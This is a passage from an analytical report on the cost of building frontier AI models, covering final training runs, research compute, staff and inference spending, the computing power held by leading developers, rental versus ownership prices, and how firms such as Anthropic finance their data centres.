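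Anthropic's statement still weakens the simplest argument for concentration, which is that only the largest companies can afford the final training run. If "frontier" means the most computation, a final run now costs about a billion dollars. If it means the highest capability, some final runs at or near the frontier may cost a few hundred million or less. Many AI companies raised that much in 2025, so the price of the final run alone would not exclude them. But a developer also has to pay for staff and a lot of experiments.

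The cost of a frontier training run will probably keep rising. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from a cost of about $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if a shortage of memory chips keeps hardware expensive. This scenario depends heavily on the assumption that developers will keep using 2.5 times as much computation each year as the year before.

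Developers will also find it harder to scale up by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in computation. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. After that, a larger run needs more chips working at once, and the money needed to buy them would rise faster than the amortised cost.

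### Why the estimates have become less certain

When a developer publishes enough details, outsiders can estimate training compute in two ways and compare the results. Epoch AI uses Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, as an example. Meta reported 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which at 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%.

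Few frontier developers now publish detailed figures on their training runs. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, only 225 have a cost estimate and 63 have a utilisation figure. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models have no figure for computation, and many of these are the newest leading ones. A run with no published figure may therefore be larger than the largest known run.

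The estimates that do exist can have very wide margins of error. Epoch AI grades them by confidence, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of the speculative grade because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The billion-dollar forecast therefore starts from one of the less certain estimates in the database.

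As a last resort, Epoch AI infers a model's training computation from its benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose computation is known. This works badly when one developer has much better training methods than the others, because a good score then looks like evidence of a large run. Outsiders' estimates made by other methods can also be far off. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut his estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000.

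In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs, the model has to write out many attempts at each task before the developer can score them. Writing them is inference, which produces one token at a time and leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about the actual figure.

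Low utilisation makes each operation more expensive, so two runs with the same FLOP can have very different costs. The next table uses the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run again, at $2 an hour, with 35% utilisation for everything except reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, the run costs $800 million.

| Share of FLOP in reinforcement learning | At 20% utilisation | At 10% utilisation | At 5% utilisation |
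|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $920 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

Developers rarely say what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning, and that share matters more as they rely on the method for more of their progress. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The $160 million figure for a Claude model also depends on this share. If half of the model's 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would cost $360 million.

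More disclosure would narrow these ranges. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, after OpenAI had published its own, and noted that labs rarely share such data. Loss does not directly measure cost, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how developers allocate their computing. If those reports gave the share of computing spending that goes to final training runs, outsiders could multiply it by the computing bill in Anthropic's prospectus to estimate what those runs cost, without guessing at FLOP, utilisation or price.

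## What the rest of a developer's budget pays for

OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on research compute, meaning all the computing it used to develop models. About a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. Two much smaller Chinese developers also spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Developing a model may therefore take far more money than a company has, even if it can afford the final training run.

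### Research compute outside the final run

For some time, OpenAI was the only developer with a published estimate of this kind. In January 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese maker of chatbots and video generators, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu compared that spending with their own estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost.

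| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the developer had published too little, and converted it to dollars with the usual cost formula. They matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later because developers pay for computing some months before a model comes out.

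Because utilisation and chip prices are uncertain, the whole calculation was run 50,000 times with values for both drawn at random from a likely range. Each run applied one utilisation rate and one price to all models, on the reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low errors partly cancel, making the results look more certain than they are.

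The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, basic research, models the developer never releases, and synthetic data (training material that other models generate). Scaling laws let a developer try a change on several small models and estimate how it would work in a large one before risking hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because the research behind Hailuo is still counted in the total.

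Z.ai's share is probably a little too high because its disclosed figure covers only computing rented from others, not research on its own machines. The total also looks low. Epoch AI separately puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the six months before.

The share also depends on which period of spending is matched to the models. If OpenAI's research spending was tripling each year, using a period three months earlier would shrink the total by about a quarter and raise the share for final runs from 9.6% to about 12.6%, which is still a small minority.

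These figures are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers debug. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations but only 9.6% of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to put a larger share of their budgets into final training runs, since they can skip some of the leaders' experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the comparison covers three companies and the margins of error are wide.

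The shares also reflect what companies chose to spend, which may be more than they needed to. A rich developer can afford experiments that a poorer one would skip, including research for models that are years away. Still, if the three companies are typical, each dollar spent on final runs comes with roughly $4 to $10 of research compute in total.

### Staff and other costs

Computing for research is in turn only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI has broken down the operating expenses of three companies.

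| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included in staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
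| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Those for Anthropic come from press reports published before its prospectus, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the whole cost of providing the service was computing.

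Anthropic's later disclosures give some support to the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's computing bill at $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025. If the year's total was $6.8 billion, as the press reports imply, the second half cost $4.5 billion, which is plausible given that the bill reached $8.9 billion in the following six months.

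For some models, staff are the largest development cost after computing. Cottier and colleagues broke down the development cost of four well-known models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff accounted for roughly 30% to 50% of the total, energy for 2% to 6%, and hardware for most of the rest. Developers that rent their computing rarely see energy as a separate cost, because the rent includes it.

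Staff seem to account for a somewhat smaller share of spending at the two Chinese companies. Excluding inference and other costs, staff made up 25% of the budget at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, even though these figures probably include people who don't do research. The companies may pay lower salaries, or they may spend more on experiments than Cottier and colleagues allowed for. Either way, a few tens of millions of dollars was enough to employ a team that could train a competitive model, so salaries alone would exclude far fewer companies than the cost of computing does.

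OpenAI's budget is much larger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Half is only a rough estimate of computing's share, because some of those payments may have been for other things and OpenAI also rents computing elsewhere.

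Anthropic's latest figures are similar. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its operating expenses at $17.5 billion for July to September 2026. Computing accounted for about $9.8 billion, or 56%. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. That leaves nearly $6 billion for everything else in one quarter, more than OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024.

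### The balance between research and inference

OpenAI used more of its computing for research than for inference in 2024 and divided it about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference would be expected to take a larger share as a company gains users, but research spending still appears to have grown. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, which would put research at over $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024.

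At Anthropic, by contrast, inference seems to have become a smaller share of the computing bill. It was about 40% in 2025, according to press reports, but Downing puts the cost of serving customers at less than a third for the first half of 2026. Both figures are estimates, and the difference in sources could explain part of the drop. Still, it is striking that inference didn't take a larger share, since Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

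A likely explanation is that serving customers took up a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue. Inference cost the company about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and at most about 18 cents in the first half of 2026, so it could put most of its additional computing into research.

No comparable split is available for OpenAI in 2026, but by a rough calculation, even a record-breaking run now takes a small share of research compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research, GPT-6 Astra's final run, which cost $750 million to $1.5 billion, took 3% to 6% of the year's research compute. All of OpenAI's final runs together took more, because it released other models that year.

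The same calculation gives a similar share for Anthropic. If it spent about $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, costing $160 million to $560 million, would have used 3% to 9% of that.

Research is also becoming harder to separate from inference. AI agents now write much of the code for experiments, and running those agents is inference even though the purpose is research. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Those prices are probably well above what it costs OpenAI to run the agents. Growth that fast can't continue for long, but it means that a developer's inference bill may include more and more research.

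### How fast computing bills have grown

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Both companies' computing bills have grown faster than the cost of the most expensive final training run, which has only about doubled each year since GPT-4.

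The next table shows Anthropic's bill by quarter. It combines the half-year totals with ratios from the prospectus, as reported in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the figure of 58% of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
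| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.77 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $0.58 |

Computing costs fell relative to revenue through the middle of 2026 because revenue grew even faster than they did. The third-quarter increase in computing costs came largely from computing that Anthropic rented at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on these short-term rentals, about half of its computing costs for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts.

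Some of the growth in spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing. A newcomer without long-term contracts would presumably have to pay those prices for much of the computing it used.

### Why "training spending" is too narrow

Press reports often describe a developer's entire research compute as the cost of training. For example, the news site The Information reported the $4.1 billion for Anthropic as the company's 2025 spending on training its models, but Epoch AI took it to mean all research compute. The figure is probably at least seven times the cost of training one model, if Anthropic's runs that year were no larger than most of those in 2026.

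Research compute adds to the cost of entry. At the three companies' ratios, a developer that spent $160 million on a final run would also spend $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion on research compute, and one that spent $1.5 billion would also spend $6.6 billion to $15.6 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025, could pay for the smaller programme but not the larger one. It would also need money for staff and for its next model.

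A newcomer could spend less than this if it avoided failed experiments or learned from what others had published. But it can't skip the research, because it needs the results to decide what the final run should be. The barrier is better described as the cost of running a research programme for several years, and final runs are a small part of that cost.

### Customers now pay for research

Developers differ enormously in how much of their spending their customers cover.

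| Developer | Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 17% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 9% |

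Customers paid for almost all of Anthropic's spending in 2026, including billions of dollars of research. MiniMax and Z.ai still depended on investors for most of theirs. Their finances may have improved since 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

This favours companies that already have customers, because a newcomer has to persuade investors to pay for several years of research before it has much to sell. Google and Meta depend less on AI customers because they can also spend their advertising profits.

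Anthropic was once such a newcomer. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million, less than a tenth of its computing bill, and investors paid the difference. Matching Anthropic's computing would have cost a company $433 million a year in 2023, but would cost close to $40 billion a year in late 2026.

Investors may lend such sums based on revenue they expect a company to earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged in early 2026, before revenue surged. This weakens the claim that research money has to come from existing customers. But Anthropic already had revenue of nearly $9 billion a year when it announced those plans, so the example is little evidence of what a company with no customers could borrow.

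OpenAI also still needs outside money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of over $40 billion a year by August 2026. That is about three times the rate of a year earlier, but less than the $50 billion it has committed to computing for the year.

The leaders' revenue is not secure either. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Williams (2026) warns in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the computing it has already promised to buy. If cheaper rivals keep pushing prices down, Anthropic's customers may fund less of its research.

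## Who uses AI computing power, and how they pay for it

Five American developers probably used a little less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, owned almost none of what they used. A company can therefore reach the frontier without buying data centres if it can rent enough chips at a price it can afford. That price depends heavily on the length of the contract it can sign, which favours developers that investors and suppliers already trust.

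### Computing power at five developers

Epoch AI estimated each developer's total computing power for research, training and inference, in H100-equivalents. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
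| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI divisions of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most computing power, but Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

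OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It reported this as electrical power, with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling about one quarter earlier. Epoch AI then checked the result by dividing OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices. This check gave 1.64 million for 2025, close to the main estimate, but 506,000 for 2024, about a third above that year's main estimate.

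The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate could easily be biased. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, although by the memo's estimate it had nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, which rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

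For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from what Google owned and worked down:

$$4.98 \text{ million owned} \times 0.69 \text{ in operation} \times 0.46 \text{ for DeepMind} \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The 46% is the least reliable number here. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing serves its cloud business, but it doesn't publish DeepMind's share, which could be from a third to two-thirds. Meta's figure has the same problem, because Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has described its Colossus data centres near Memphis in some detail. The documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, apparently because it allows for a chance that another block of chips was already running.

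A ranking by ownership would look very different from one by use. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear. Use is the better measure of who can build a frontier model, since developers can train a model as well on rented chips as on their own. But ownership matters when chips are scarce, because the owner decides who gets them.

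### The rest of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter by Josh You, compares the five developers' computing power with the world total. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but customers had not installed all of them. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the computing power in operation, and the labs inside Google and Meta had about 15%.

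These shares add up to less than half, but not by much. Epoch AI's later estimates in the table total 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million.

The remaining chips run recommendation systems, open-weight models, smaller developers' language models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. So there are enough chips for another frontier developer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about five and a half months, is 0.6% of 16 million. But a newcomer would have to outbid the companies now using those chips, and Epoch AI found that by May 2026 rental prices had already risen about 30% since the start of the year.

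OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to take a larger share. Josh You's illustration supposes that the two together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year, while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then:

$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

If the two companies' 20% share of the world's AI computing power grew by a third each year, it would double to 40% in about 2.4 years and reach about 84% after five years. After 5.6 years, the two companies would be using every AI chip in the world. If the combined share of all five developers grew at the same rate from 38%, they would be using every chip in 3.4 years.

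The leading developers' share of the world's computing cannot exceed 100%, so eventually their computing can grow only as fast as the world's. Josh You argues that the world could not keep up with a fourfold increase each year. Chips become perhaps 30% more cost-effective annually, so buying four times as much computing each year means spending about three times as much. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, yearly spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's current output. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise the leading developers will have to expand their computing more slowly, perhaps after taking most of the world's supply.

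He does not expect progress to stop at that point. Constant spending would still add chips every year, and developers can train new models on the chips they already have. OpenAI already seems to expect somewhat slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

### Owning and renting

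Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the cost can reach $50 billion.

The annual cost is more relevant to the price of computing than the initial $38 billion, which few developers could pay at once. Epoch AI spread the initial cost over the life of the equipment, included a return for the people who financed it, and got a total of $8.5 billion a year. That total rises to about $13 billion if the chips remain useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they remain useful for seven.

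By Epoch AI's figures for power use, a gigawatt of recent Nvidia servers provides about 1.21 million H100-equivalents. The cost to the owner is then:

$$\frac{\$8.5 \text{ billion}}{1.21 \text{ million} \times 8760 \text{ hours}} \approx \$0.80 \text{ per H100-equivalent hour}$$

Renters pay more than this, as the next table shows. Its rental prices come from Epoch AI, directly or by simple division.

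| Arrangement | Approximate price per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| Owning a one-gigawatt data centre | $0.80 |
| Three-year rental, August 2025 | $1.30–$1.60 |
| One-year rental, 2024 | A little over $2 |
| Google's rental from SpaceX, starting October 2026 | $4.50 |

The last row is surprisingly high. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The contract may cover more than chips, and the market was much tighter in 2026 than in 2025, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from contract length.

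Anthropic pays more for short-term computing, which is better evidence that contract length affects price, although its prospectus doesn't give the size of the difference. Suppliers have good reason to discount long contracts, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and a customer that leaves early may be hard to replace.

A newcomer therefore has to choose between a multi-year commitment and a much higher annual price. Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents on three-year terms at 2025 prices would cost $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, for a total commitment of $3.4 billion to $4.2 billion. Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion would cover the first year but not the full commitment. At the price Google is paying SpaceX, the same chips would cost $3.9 billion for a single year.

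### From investors' money to chips

Anthropic's finances show how a developer can move from paying for computing with investors' money to borrowing against future revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon alone invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon also agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, so Anthropic can borrow more as its computing bills grow.

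Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but the final offering was larger, at about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than even that. Its October prospectus left the total blank. Rijo reports that an amendment on 2 November put it at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

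Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue it would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. It may still be able to pay, because revenue was growing quickly and Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion before the share sale.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts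 with a minimum spend, much as its own suppliers do.

Developers accept this mismatch because they have to order computing before they know how much they will need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages because the company had too little capacity. Buying too much could be worse. According to EconoTimes, Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its expected growth, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short. Outsiders can't check how cautious that scenario is.

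Some of the commitments may also be less firm than they appear from the total. InterCapital, an investment firm, notes that either side could end Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back. Other agreements require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

### Borrowing against a lease

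Anthropic can also get chips without buying them or relying on a cloud company's existing stock. Epoch AI traced how it did this for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

1. Anthropic promised to lease the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo, an investment firm, manages.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
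4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Broadcom gains from selling more chips, and lenders trust it more than a young company with only a short record of fast revenue growth. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom guaranteed, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it didn't. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last.

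The buildings have separate financing. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest. Lenders evidently saw considerable risk there, perhaps because the developer might finish the buildings late.

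Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI computing power. That seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee shows that some lenders would even accept the risk that Anthropic doesn't repay them, but a newcomer without a large supplier behind it might not get similar terms.

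Anthropic is now using such leases to build up its own capacity, in a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that partners will find the sites and run the data centres, and that the five-year leases will total $125.2 billion in rent before interest. Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of the programme, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Anthropic expects this to cost less in the long run than renting from cloud companies. The gap between $0.80 and $1.30 an hour may explain why, although Anthropic will still have to pay its partners.

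### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google has more roles in Anthropic's business than any other company. It has invested in Anthropic, guarantees some of the rent on its data centres and makes many of the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google also buys access to Anthropic's models and sells its own competing Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, supply it, buy from it and compete with it.

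Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce, and that they may learn enough about its business to compete with it better. Google has a strong incentive to give DeepMind the chips it needs, but it would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment if it treated Anthropic badly.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined such arrangements between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies gained shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such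 terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other AI companies to get computing power and engineers. The report was a study, not a legal case against the companies.

The developers have since become less dependent on any one supplier. OpenAI, which once relied mainly on Microsoft, now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic has added Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave and others. It has also built software that distributes its work across chips from four makers, and it says building this software took years of investment. A newcomer probably couldn't switch between suppliers as easily.

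Large suppliers don't necessarily get voting rights when they invest in an AI company. Anthropic says "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of its shares that generally has no voting rights. The suppliers' influence probably comes mostly from the chips they control.

### How the hyperscalers pay

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2025 figure is more than the $344.7 billion that investors put into all privately held AI companies that year. Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion, which must be partly a forecast. That would pay for about 20 gigawatts of AI data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt, but some of the money goes to warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing.

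The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. By July, FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together to spend more than $690 billion.

Published figures for individual companies can be wrong. Stanford HAI states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, at least 64% more than the $91.4 billion in Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet's October 2025 forecast, reported by Android Central, was $91 billion to $93 billion. Alphabet did plan to exceed $150 billion in 2026. It first forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) put the plan at up to $205 billion.

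The hyperscalers used to fund their capital expenditure from the cash their businesses generate, but that is becoming difficult. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of five of these companies from 2023 to early 2026 and found that capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew 23%. On those trends, the group's capital expenditure would overtake its cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was close. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028.

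*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

Epoch AI notes that all five companies are still profitable, because the cost of a data centre counts against profit gradually over its life. But the hyperscalers now depend partly on outside investors, as Anthropic does. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers that rent computing power would probably find less new capacity available, even if their own finances were sound.

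### The case that renting is enough

Anthropic is the best evidence that a company can reach the frontier without its own data centres. It built some of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 almost entirely on rented chips. A large stock of chips was not enough to put Meta among the leaders. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly twice what Anthropic rented, but was still trying to catch up in 2026. Much of Meta's computing power served its social networks, though its AI division alone probably had about as much as Anthropic.

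SpaceX, for example, owns about 1.4 million H100-equivalents but rents a large part of them to competitors of its own AI business, SpaceXAI. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google's contract covers about as much computing power as Colossus 1 provides. At full rates, SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and a third customer, Reflection AI, bring in nearly $28 billion a year. An owner may earn more by renting out its chips than by training its own models on them, so it may be willing to supply even a direct competitor.

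Of the three customers, Reflection AI is the most relevant to newcomers because it is a startup. It agreed to pay $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. At Google's price, that would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly two and a half months at 35% utilisation. A startup can therefore rent enough computing power for a final training run as large as those Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. But 46,000 H100-equivalents is about 4% of what Anthropic had for all purposes at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has added much more since then.

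## Why high fixed costs leave few producers

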